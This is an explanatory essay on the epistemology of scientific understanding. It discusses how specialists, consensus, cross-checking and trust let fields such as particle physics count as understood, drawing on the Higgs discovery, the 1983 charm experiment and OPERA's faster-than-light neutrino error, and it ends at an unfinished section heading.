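# How a Scientific Field Comes to Count as Understood: Specialists, Consensus, Prediction and Public Trust

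## What it means to say that a field is understood

The Higgs boson is an elementary particle, a ripple in a field that fills all of space and gives other elementary particles, such as the electron, their mass. Physicists predicted it in 1964 and found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Textbooks now treat its existence as settled, and most educated people would list particle physics among the fields that science understands. Yet a theorist who can derive the particle's properties usually could not repair the collider's magnets, the magnets' engineers need not follow the derivation, and most of the taxpayers who funded the collider can do neither. Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, ask how a scientific field can count as understood when knowledge of it is divided in this way.

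### Hubble and the collider

In *Science beyond individual understanding*, an essay written before the Higgs boson was discovered, the physicist Michael Nielsen compared research at the Large Hadron Collider with the work of Edwin Hubble, the American astronomer who gathered the evidence in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. Hubble relied on an advanced telescope, instruments for splitting starlight into its colours, and Einstein's special theory of relativity. One dedicated person could learn all of this in a matter of years, so in some sense Hubble completely understood his own discovery. Results from the collider depend on particle theory, many clever ideas in the engineering of the accelerator and its detectors, and complex algorithms and statistics, and nobody understands all of this except in outline. Nielsen predicted that if the Higgs boson were found, no single person would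 be able to say "I understand how we discovered this" in the way Hubble could. Instead, a large group of people would jointly claim to understand the pieces and how they fit together.

Nielsen's point is that the collider involves too many distinct deep ideas for one person to master. Learning what the Higgs boson is takes several years of hard work, but many people have done it. Understanding in his sense also doesn't require memorising every detail. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people deeply understand all the techniques used to read it, and the rest is the rote labour of identifying the base pairs. Nielsen's other example of something too large for one person to master is a mathematical proof, the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The proof took about 100 mathematicians and 500 journal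 articles between 1955 and 1983, and repairing one serious gap in it later took a two-volume supplement of 1,300 pages.

Hubble also relied on other people's measurements. Most of the galaxy velocities in his 1929 paper came from another astronomer, Vesto Slipher, and his distances depended on a relation between how bright certain pulsating stars are and how quickly they pulse, which Henrietta Leavitt had worked out at Harvard. But he could have gone through Slipher's and Leavitt's work and judged it for himself in a small part of his career, whereas no physicist could do the same for all the work behind the discovery of the Higgs boson.

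### Knowing that, grasping why, and having the grounds

People use the word "understood" for at least three different achievements, and in the case of the Higgs boson they lie far apart.

The least demanding kind of knowledge is knowing that a claim is true. A newspaper reader can learn that the Higgs boson exists and know very little else about it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, confirming that the physicist has unsurpassed credentials, and still having no notion of what a quark is. Hardwig admits that it sounds paradoxical to say he could know something he does not even understand, but he keeps this as one of two options. The other is that only a community has the knowledge and no single member does.

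Understanding why the claim is true requires more. The weak nuclear force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In their simplest form, the equations for this force require the particles that carry it to have no mass, but experiments show that these particles are heavy. The Higgs field gives them mass without changing the structure of the equations, and in the standard version of the theory, a field of this kind comes with a new particle. Many physicists, and a good number of their students, can explain this properly and answer questions about it.

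Understanding why a claim is true differs from grasping the full justification for believing it, because the reasons why something is so are often not the reasons anyone has for believing it. The philosopher Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred. The moon's passage in front of the sun explains the eclipse, but a person's grounds for believing that it occurred might be a photograph or a friend's report. For the Higgs boson, the explanation came 48 years before the evidence. In medicine, the evidence often comes first. Trials show that lithium works as a psychiatric treatment, but as Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, nobody has a complete account of its mechanism.

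Nielsen therefore denies only that anyone understands the full justification. Thousands of people know what the Higgs boson is and can say why the theory needs it, but no one person understands the whole case for its existence, from the magnets to the statistics.

### Why philosophers separate understanding from knowledge

A student who memorises facts from a textbook may know a great deal but understand very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* observes that it is much harder to imagine someone who understands plenty but knows hardly anything. Knowledge can also come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. The things people try to understand, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, have many parts that depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*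 (2021) traces this concern with connection back to the Greek word *episteme*, which translators usually render as "knowledge" but several scholars now think is closer to "understanding". Modern philosophers nevertheless gave most of their attention to knowledge until the end of the twentieth century.

Jonathan Kvanvig did much to change that with a 2003 book, whose argument starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A traveller who merely has a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the road, so what does knowledge add? DePaul and Grimm (2007) lay out his answer in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig’s The Value of Knowledge*. A true belief is no more valuable for having come from a reliable source, just as a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers have also added conditions to the definition of knowledge to exclude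 justified beliefs that are true only by luck, but Kvanvig finds these conditions so contrived that nobody has reason to care about meeting them. He finds more to value in understanding. On his account, understanding why something is so means seeing real connections between one's belief about it and other things one believes, and seeing them has a value that the truth of the belief does not already supply.

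Duncan Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating understanding as an achievement. He values it because it takes ability or the overcoming of an obstacle, whereas a person who believes a true report often owes the success to whoever made it. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects them to keep asking questions until they see how the pull produces the effect. Critics answer that some understanding takes very little effort, since anyone can understand that the tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it. This is a good objection to the claim that every piece of understanding is an achievement, but it has little force for a subject the size of particle physics, where seeing how the parts depend on one another takes years.

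Philosophers of science had their own reason for avoiding the word. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of explanation, pointed out that a bad explanation can leave people feeling that they have understood, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt replied by separating this feeling from understanding itself, which he looked for in what scientists can do. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he describes understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. Under the test in his later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For instance, a physicist who pictures a gas as a swarm of moving molecules can tell at once that heating it in a sealed vessel will raise the pressure. The result of the test depends on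 the scientists as well as the theory, since people with different training may not find the same theory intelligible.

De Regt accepts that understanding does not require a true theory, a consequence of his account that many philosophers resist. On this view, a medieval astronomer who skilfully used an Earth-centred model to predict eclipses had some understanding of the heavens. Pritchard disagrees, at least about the causes of particular events. He holds that a man who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring started does not understand why his house burned down, even if his explanation is coherent.

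Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Much of the dispute over this view is about whether a person can come to understand something by luck. Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader whose misreadings happen to turn an error-filled history of the Comanche into a true one, and he is willing to say that this reader understands the history. Grimm and Pritchard both find that implausible. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, a survey of the debate, Hannon is unpersuaded by several other cases meant to separate understanding from knowledge. He notes that "you understand why, but you do not know why" sounds wrong even to Alison Hills, who defends the separation. Philosophers who agree with Grimm can also say that the memorising student lacks further knowledge of how the facts bear on each other. The dispute matters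 little for judging whether a field is understood, because both camps agree that accepting a list of true statements is not enough. Both look for a grasp of how and why things are so, which a person shows by explaining them, predicting them and answering unrehearsed questions.

### A matter of degree

Two people may both know that faulty wiring burned down a house, but if only one can explain how wires overheat and why the walls caught fire so fast, that person understands the fire better. Christoph Kelp (2017), in *Towards a knowledge-based account of understanding*, ties such differences to how well connected a person's knowledge is. Someone who collects the facts of a subject one at a time from separate informants may learn them all without seeing how they are connected.

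Because understanding comes in degrees, a person can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it. If every belief had to be true, a leading expert who was wrong about one minor detail would not understand the subject. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows some central beliefs to be false. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has grasped something about evolution, despite being slightly wrong, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus thought the Earth travelled around the sun in a circle, Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and later astronomers revised Kepler's account. Elgin counts each step as an advance in understanding, although no one claims that astronomers have reached the final truth.

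The Standard Model, the central theory of particle physics, leaves out gravity and has no particle that would account for dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Physicists know this and still say, reasonably, that they understand a great deal about elementary particles. Heidari and Mohseni describe understanding as an ideal that a scientific community pursues without fully attaining it. Calling a field understood therefore means that it has come far enough for some purpose, and people can disagree about how far is enough.

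### Relying on other people

No physicist can gather all the evidence for the Higgs boson alone, so each has to accept much of it on other people's word. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for learning something by being told it, without seeing the evidence, whether the source is a journal article, a textbook or a witness in court. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers regard it as an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to acquire knowledge as broad as people usually think they have.

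People can pass on knowledge by testimony more easily than they can pass on understanding. One person can let another know that the next train arrives at 4:15 by saying so. A teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure the students will understand it, because they still have to see for themselves how the parts of the explanation fit together. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can pass on understanding at all. Grimm disagrees, and gives the example of a colleague who arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic", after which everyone understands why. This works because the listeners already know how traffic delays people. In particle physics, the equivalent background takes years to acquire, so a layperson can learn in a minute that the Higgs boson exists and still have almost no understanding of why.

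Testimony is one form of epistemic dependence, the reliance on another person's evidence or judgement because one cannot, or cannot reasonably, obtain or assess it oneself. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B may never have made the inquiry, may lack the talent to make it, and may be unable to follow A's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, doubts that he could ever acquire the evidence for his own belief in relativity. He still thinks the belief is rational, because people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions. He adds, more contentiously, that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi (2007) rejects this last point in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*.

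In Hardwig's formula, A is the expert and B the layperson. An expert is someone whose sustained training and inquiry in a subject make error less likely, though still possible, and a layperson is someone without that training. Both terms are relative to a subject. A specialist in particle detectors is a layperson about most of the theory, and Hardwig observes that experts constantly act as laypeople within their own fields, because nobody gets to the forefront of research by rechecking all the earlier work.

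This kind of dependence works best when the experts agree. Hardwig concedes that when they disagree, a layperson who cannot tell which of them are better has no rational way to pick a side and should suspend belief where possible. Consensus is stable agreement on a claim among nearly all the researchers competent to judge it. It removes that difficulty, although researchers can also agree for poor reasons.

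A theory can explain a phenomenon, but understanding always involves someone who understands, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) stress. It is disputed whether a whole community can fill that role. Either way, the standing of particle physics depends on more than what any one physicist grasps. Each result passes through a chain of specialists between the machine and the published claim, and those specialists need grounds for trusting one another. Researchers who were free to disagree have to end up agreeing. The theory has to predict things that nobody used in building it, and people outside physics, who can check almost none of this directly, have to decide whether to believe the physicists.

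## How chains of specialists produce results that nobody masters whole

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, observed that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science. Yet scientists as a body hold opinions and act on them when they decide which papers journals will print, who gets a university post and what goes into the textbooks. Polanyi wanted to know how thousands of specialists could form a joint opinion about work that almost none of them could follow.

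### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Polanyi argued that a scientist can usually judge work in an area somewhat wider than their own specialty, and that other people specialise in parts of that wider area. For example, a physicist who calibrates a detector's response to photons, the particles of light, can tell whether a colleague has handled electrons sensibly. That colleague can in turn judge some of the work on particles that decay into electrons. Each scientist belongs to several groups with overlapping competence, so the groups link into chains and networks that, he claimed, run from astronomy to medicine. Each scientist holds only a fragment of the resulting scientific opinion and endorses the rest at second hand, by relying on neighbours who rely on neighbours of their own.

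Polanyi compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If helpers divide the pieces equally and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit each other. If each helper gets a full set instead, the team hardly does better than its best member would alone. The helpers do well only when they work in sight of each other, so that each can watch one part of the puzzle and add a piece as soon as someone else's makes it possible. Nobody needs to know the finished picture. Polanyi added that putting one person in charge would limit the group to what that person could do alone. That claim fits modern particle physics badly, because building a collider requires a good deal of central planning.

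Polanyi's chains mainly spread agreement about standards, meaning what counts as accurate, plausible and important work. An astronomer accepts a medical finding without checking it, relying on medical researchers to hold each other to standards much like those in astronomy. Scientists can apply these standards very quickly. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but shrugged and did not think them worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring the experiments, though he admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of real merit.

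In 1969 the American psychologist Donald Campbell offered a similar picture, which he called the fish-scale model of omniscience. Each specialist is like a narrow scale that overlaps its neighbours, and together the scales cover the whole fish. Campbell complained that universities don't arrange scholars this way, because departments draw people towards the core of each discipline and leave gaps between disciplines. He wanted specialties to stay narrow but some of them to straddle the boundaries, and Hodgson (2022) stresses in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* that this was not a call for unlimited interdisciplinarity. Fields seem to differ in how well they connect. *Finding knowledge paths among scientific disciplines* (2013) reports that subjects such as chemistry and biochemistry, many of whose journals are also classified under other subjects, tended to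 have shorter average paths to other disciplines.

### Ninety-nine authors and forty-seven events

Hardwig used a real experiment to show how much the physicists behind a single result can depend on one another. In 1983 a team of 99 physicists reported how readily high-energy photons produce charm quarks when they strike protons. These quarks are heavier relatives of the ones in ordinary matter, and particles that contain them fall apart in about a trillionth of a second or less. The team made its photons by bouncing laser light off a beam of electrons at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California. It then sent the photons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen where cameras photograph the trails of bubbles that charged particles leave.

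William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, one of the 99, told Hardwig what the work involved. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. For the analysis, the team split into five geographical groups, which looked at two and a half million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and ran the measurements through computers. They found 47 charm events and discarded any that other particles could have imitated, which left 37 for the published figure.

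The West Coast group did about a third of the analysis, and its 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on that share. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the analysis took around 180 person-years and the whole experiment around 280, or seven careers of forty years each. Even a physicist who lived long enough to do it alone would have finished too late for the result to be useful, because Bugg expected another group to measure the lifetimes of charmed particles considerably better within three years and thought the paper would no longer be of general interest after five.

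Some of this dependence came from the amount of work. Two physicists examining pictures in different cities could have swapped their piles of pictures, but neither had time to redo the other's. Andersen (2016), in *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, notes that even people with nearly the same training depend on each other when they divide up a task this large.

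The authors also relied on people with skills they lacked. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to the theory that their results might require, although the chance of such changes was much of the reason for doing the experiment. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. According to Bugg, many people named on such an article won't even know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team met to argue about the methods of analysis and how to present them. The experiment was large for its time, but solitary work was already rare. Of 42 articles on elementary particles that the same journal published over three months in 1983, only five had a single author.

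Hardwig describes a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe something. The same description fits these physicists. B may also ask a third person, C, whether A is reliable, and then B relies on C's grounds for thinking that A has the evidence. A patient does this when taking a family doctor's word about a heart specialist. However long the chain is, it must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a fact merely by citing other people's belief in it.

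In research, several such chains meet. Hardwig represents this with five people, using m, n, o and p for the claims they make:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, then o is true.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o are true, then p is true.
- E knows that D knows that p.

In a simplified version of the charm experiment, A reads the beam counters, and C works out from the readings how many photons passed through the hydrogen. B establishes that the pictures contain 37 genuine charm events. D divides the number of events by the number of photons, with some corrections, to find how readily photons produce charm. D understands how the numbers combine but takes both of them on trust, while E, a theorist who uses D's result, takes all of it on trust. Hardwig argues that we must still count the result as known,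 because otherwise most modern research would not produce knowledge. He leaves open whether the knower is an individual or the group.

The scheme leaves out Polanyi's overlaps. In it, C accepts m simply because A knows it, but a real C would often know enough about beam counters to ask how A had calibrated them and to notice a bad answer. Specialists in a working chain usually combine trust with some checking of this kind.

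### Two detectors and one new particle

By 2012 the chains had become much longer. The ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, each listed nearly 3,000 authors in its paper announcing the Higgs boson. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012) dedicated its paper, *Observation of a New Particle*, to colleagues who had not lived to see the full impact of their contributions.

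The Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists have to infer its presence from what it leaves behind, such as a pair of photons. To discover it, accelerator engineers steered beams of protons into each other, and detector specialists measured what flew out. Their equipment in the CMS detector included 75,848 lead tungstate crystals that recorded the energy of photons and electrons. Other teams built electronics that picked out promising collisions in less than four millionths of a second, and a computer farm that reduced up to 100,000 of these per second to about 500 for storage. Software specialists wrote programs, run at computing centres around the world, that turned the stored signals into particles with energies and directions. Physicists simulated collisions to learn what a Higgs boson would look like in the detector, searched for five kinds of decay and combined the results statistically.

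The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, relied on calculations from 45 cited works to work out how many Higgs bosons to expect. These citations fit well with Hardwig's earlier remark that most footnotes citing other research are appeals to authority.

Some checks tested many steps at once. CMS physicists calibrated their photon measurements with the Z boson, a particle whose mass earlier experiments had measured precisely. They took electrons from Z decays, processed their signals as if they came from photons, and used the known mass as a reference. A physicist who knew little about crystals or electronics could still see whether the whole system reproduced that mass.

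The collaborations also had to guard against their own expectations. Both had seen hints in their 2011 data of a particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), roughly 133 times the mass of a proton, so everyone knew where the Higgs boson was likely to appear. A team that adjusts which events it selects while looking at the data near that mass can create a peak by accident.

To prevent this, both collaborations used blinded analysis, in which researchers fix their methods before they see the result. CMS approved and fixed its selection procedures before anyone examined the new data in the region of interest. ATLAS fixed its methods for the searches for decays into two photons or two Z bosons before looking at the 2012 data. In its search for decays into two W bosons, it hid the data in the range from 110 to 140 GeV until its predictions matched the data in samples dominated by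 ordinary processes.

In each collaboration, members who had not worked on an analysis also reviewed it before publication. CMS physicists repeated their two-photon search in different ways. The main analysis, which used machine learning to sort the events, found an excess of 4.1 standard deviations, a measure of how far a result lies from what chance would typically produce. A simpler sorting method gave 3.7. A third analysis gave 4.6 using a different model of the background, the ordinary processes that also produce pairs of photons. All three used the same collisions and the same detector, so they are not three separate discoveries. But the simpler method also found the excess, so a fault in the main sorting software could hardly have produced it.

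By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at five standard deviations, or five sigma. If no new particle existed, background alone would produce an excess at least that large in about one in 3.5 million experiments. CMS reached 5.0 sigma by combining its five searches. ATLAS reached 5.9 sigma, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 in a billion.

This is the probability of seeing such an excess by chance at one particular mass, not the probability that the Higgs boson doesn't exist. Physicists who search a wide range of masses have more opportunities to find a fluke. The calculation also covers only chance and the sources of error that someone thought to include, so a high sigma value gives no protection against a fault in a detector or a program that nobody suspects.

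A second detector gives some protection. CMS measures photons with crystals and ATLAS with liquid argon, so a badly calibrated crystal in CMS cannot produce a peak in the ATLAS data. CMS measured a mass of 125.3 GeV and ATLAS measured 126.0 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV, so the two results are consistent.

But the two experiments were not fully independent. Both used protons from the same accelerator. Physicists from the two collaborations had developed the statistical method together. Both teams simulated their detectors with Geant4 and used several of the same programs to generate simulated collisions. A mistake in these shared tools could have misled both teams. CMS physicists reduced this risk in the two-photon search by estimating the background from measured data instead of simulation.

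### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose that a result depends on fifty steps, each done by a different specialist, and that one wrong step ruins it. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the probability that all fifty are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

Specialists who are each right 99 times in 100 would therefore produce a faulty result about four times in ten.

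Now suppose that neighbours with overlapping competence check every step, catch nine errors in ten and get them corrected. The probability that a step stays wrong falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which gives:

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

The specialists are no more skilled than before, and each needs to understand only one step and its surroundings. The table shows what happens when neighbours catch fewer errors.

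| Errors that neighbours catch | Probability that all fifty steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.605 |
| Half, at every step | 0.778 |
| Nine in ten, at every step | 0.951 |
| Nine in ten at 45 steps, none at the other five | 0.909 |

These figures are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors that cluster within a chain leave more results free of error than errors that are spread out. If all the errors fell in the same few projects, 99 results in 100 could be free of them, but if no two errors fell in the same project, only half would be.

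Errors do more damage when the checker is likely to make the same mistake as the specialist. Neighbours who learned from the same teachers or use the same program may miss the same errors. If neighbours catch only half of the errors, the probability of a sound result falls to 0.778. This is hard to avoid, because neighbours can judge each other's work only if they have learned some of the same things.

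Repeating the whole experiment has the same problem. Two fully independent chains of fifty well-checked steps would both be faulty only about 0.24% of the time. If they shared ten steps, much as ATLAS and CMS shared tools, both would be faulty about 1.1% of the time, nearly five times as often.

In the model, any error invalidates the result, which is too pessimistic. Many errors in real research don't affect the conclusion, and researchers catch others when their analysis gives the wrong mass for a familiar particle such as the Z boson.

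In the last row of the table, the five unchecked steps account for slightly more than half of the remaining risk. A research team can therefore gain more from finding someone who can judge an unchecked step than from another check on steps that are already well checked.

### People who can talk across specialties

Neglected steps are most likely where two specialties have little in common. Nearly all physicists study mechanics, electromagnetism and some quantum physics before they specialise, and Andersen notes that this training gives physicists from quite different branches a stable common ground. Physicists and chemists who study tiny crystals together have less common ground and must work harder to combine their contributions.

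The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described an ability that helps in such cases. Interactional expertise, as they call it, is the ability to talk competently with a field's specialists without being able to do their work, which would require contributory expertise. Collins spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, and learned to talk as they do. In a 2006 test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and most of the specialists who compared the answers could not tell which were the sociologist's.

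Scientists need the same ability within their own fields. *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, which sets out Collins and Evans's approach, describes specialties as nested inside one another. Gravitational-wave physics includes the people who build interferometers, which detect the waves, and some of those builders design the suspensions that hold the mirrors. A suspension designer may never analyse a signal from space, but has to talk with the people who do about how much the mirrors can shake before the data become useless.

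The physicists who combined the five CMS searches faced a similar task. They had to account for uncertainties that affected several searches at once, because treating one shared calibration error as five separate errors would have distorted the result. To find these shared errors, they needed to question the people who ran each search and understand their answers, even if they could not have run every search themselves.

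Andersen finds Collins and Evans's concept vague. She also complains that they have mostly used it to describe how sociologists study scientists, and have neglected how scientists from different fields produce a result together. She proposes the term "interlocking expertise" for knowing enough of another field's basic categories and concepts to connect one's own contribution to a collaborator's. People usually learn these concepts in a simplified form, so they still have to defer to the collaborator on the details. Someone who can talk across two specialties may notice that the two groups use a word differently, or that one has misunderstood what the other needs, but could easily miss an error in the details of either group's work.

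Journals have a related problem when they send an interdisciplinary paper to several referees who work alone. Each referee can judge one part, and together they may cover the whole paper, but perhaps none of them can judge how the parts fit together. An editor could combine the reports, but few editors know enough about every field involved. Andersen suggests that journals should use groups of referees with a mix of skills similar to the authors' own, although she accepts that such panels take a lot of work. Collaborations as large as ATLAS and CMS can find suitable reviewers among their own members. A small team that joins two distant fields usually can't, so its paper may be published before anyone outside the team has judged how the two halves fit together.

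## What justifies trust between specialists, and how it fails

Because specialists' competence overlaps, as Polanyi described, a physicist in the charm experiment could have questioned some of the numbers that colleagues supplied, but had to take the rest on trust. Philosophers disagree about what makes such trust reasonable. Some point to the colleagues' character, and others to the rewards, penalties and shared standards under which they work.

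### Character

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig called the rule behind trust between specialists the principle of testimony. If one scientist, A, has good grounds for thinking that a colleague, B, has sound reasons for a claim, those grounds also entitle A to accept it. A therefore needs grounds for thinking well of B. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, lists the four qualities Hardwig had in mind: B must be competent in the subject, work conscientiously, recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and be truthful. A skilled physicist who lies can pass on numbers as bad as those from an honest one who overestimates their grasp of statistics.

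Hardwig called the trust blind because he thought A has to take some of this for granted. His critics reply that A usually has plenty of evidence, such as B's record of successful predictions or other people's reports of the same result. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman describe Miller's defence of Hardwig. Suppose two equally reputable colleagues each announce a discovery, but one has defective evidence. A has the same grounds for trusting both, yet gains knowledge only from the one with sound evidence. Miller concludes that A's belief is justified partly by evidence that only the colleague has. This seems right about knowledge, but A may still have been equally reasonable in believing both.

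### Incentives and conventions

A could also rely on B without knowing anything about B's character if B would lose by lying. Blais developed this idea in 1987 by treating research as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if neither cheats. Researchers who play "tit for tat" cooperate with reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. Blais argued that this strategy is stable and could explain how scientists manage to collaborate.

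An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a researcher gets 3 points for each honest exchange of results, 5 for each exchange using made-up data, and 1 for each exchange after being exposed. After every exchange there is a 90% chance of another. An honest researcher can expect 30 points in total. A fabricator can expect 14 if the partner always notices, but about 38 if the partner notices only one fabrication in twenty. With these numbers, fabrication earns more points than honesty whenever the chance of detecting each fabrication is below one in nine. If the two researchers deal with each other only once, fabrication always earns more.

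Karen Frost-Arnold objects to Blais on these points. Some requests for information happen only once, and some researchers can't tell when a colleague has deceived them. Graduate students who do find out are rarely in a position to retaliate. Peer reviewers look for significant, well-argued work and don't audit every stage of it. Closer monitoring can also backfire, because scientists who feel distrusted may stop trying to deserve trust. Hardwig argued that institutions often fail to punish fraud, and concluded that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions." Rolin takes a more moderate and more plausible position, that good institutions can't replace good character but do make it reasonable to rely on a stranger without a long investigation.

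Even honest scientists can differ over how much evidence is enough. A team that demands very strong evidence before announcing an effect will make fewer false claims, but it will also miss more real effects or take longer to reach an answer. Wilholt, in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), describes this as a three-way trade-off between how far others can rely on a team's positive findings, how far they can rely on its negative ones, and how often the team reaches a definite answer.

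In earlier work, Wilholt argued that fields settle such trade-offs by convention. Particle physicists, for example, use a five-sigma rule, so a theorist knows roughly how large a risk of a fluke the experimenters accepted. Wilholt thought that any convention could support trust if everyone followed it. Miller objects that a field whose members agreed to tolerate very frequent errors would still be unreliable. Wilholt doesn't think incentives are enough either. How much risk to accept depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so relying on scientists includes relying on their moral judgement.

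### Opaque and translucent dependence

How much a scientist must trust a colleague also depends on how much of the colleague's work the scientist could assess. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls dependence opaque when a scientist lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it in depth, and translucent when the scientist has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague. Two physicists who examined bubble-chamber pictures in different cities depended on each other translucently, while a theorist who used their count but could not read such pictures depended on them opaquely. Wagenknecht stresses that many real cases lie in between.

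Even translucent dependence requires some trust. Jebeile (2018) points out in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* that a fully qualified colleague who sees only the output of an experiment still has to assume that someone carried it out properly. Jebeile studied the Herschel space telescope, which operated from 2009 to 2013. Its raw data passed through an operations centre, a science centre and teams responsible for the instruments before outside astronomers processed them again for their own purposes. In a sequence like this, a scientist who can't assess the incoming data will pass any errors on to the next group.

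Wagenknecht based her account partly on observing two research groups, one in molecular biology and one in planetary science. She found that trust grew slowly and that scientists seldom relied on it alone. They asked colleagues to explain their work and judged them partly by the quality of their answers. They compared what they heard with what they already knew, sought second opinions and sometimes watched each other work. They also gave weight to prestigious affiliations and publication in leading journals. Both groups worked well together, so observing them provides little evidence of how scientists behave when trust has broken down.

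These checks test competence much better than honesty, since a dishonest expert can answer technical questions as well as an honest one. In *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"* (2014), Rolin argues that scientists look for evidence of competence but assume honesty unless they have a reason for doubt. She defends this assumption on the grounds that it is morally wrong to suspect a member of one's own group without cause. The assumption makes daily work possible, but it also gives some protection to scientists who fabricate results.

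### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration, a team of more than 150 physicists, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced them by firing protons at a target, and OPERA detected a few of them 730 kilometres away, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner.

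OPERA's measurement required specialists from outside particle physics. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and Swiss and German metrology institutes checked the satellite link that synchronised the clocks at the two sites. The team blinded its analysis, and the result had a significance of six sigma. OPERA's leaders reported it without claiming a discovery. They said that months of checks had turned up no mistake, and asked other physicists to look for one.

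CERN's proton pulses were long, so some physicists suspected that OPERA had misjudged when the neutrinos set out. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, and another 20 neutrinos also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. The new run ruled out the suspected error, but it used the same clock. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, found no sign of such a loss.

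In December, OPERA physicists went over the timing equipment again. A signal carrying the satellite time reached the underground detector through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre, and they found that the connector at the end was not fully screwed in. Too little light got through, so the receiver took longer to register the signal. This left the detector's clock about 73 nanoseconds behind and made every neutrino look early by that amount. A second fault, in an oscillator that kept time between signals, worked in the opposite direction and hid about 15 nanoseconds of the error:

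73 − 15 = 58 nanoseconds

That is very close to the reported effect. To find out when the connector had come loose, the team used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. They found that OPERA's clock had shifted relative to LVD's in 2008 and stayed that way until the December inspection, so the fault affected all the neutrino data. In May 2012, OPERA and three other detectors timed new neutrinos from CERN and found no difference between their speed and the speed of light.

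OPERA's physicists found the error by inspecting a part that everyone had assumed was sound, and by comparing their clock with one that did not share the fault. Better judgement of one another's character would not have helped them, because they were honest about their doubts and the specialists they relied on were well qualified.

### Schön's transistors

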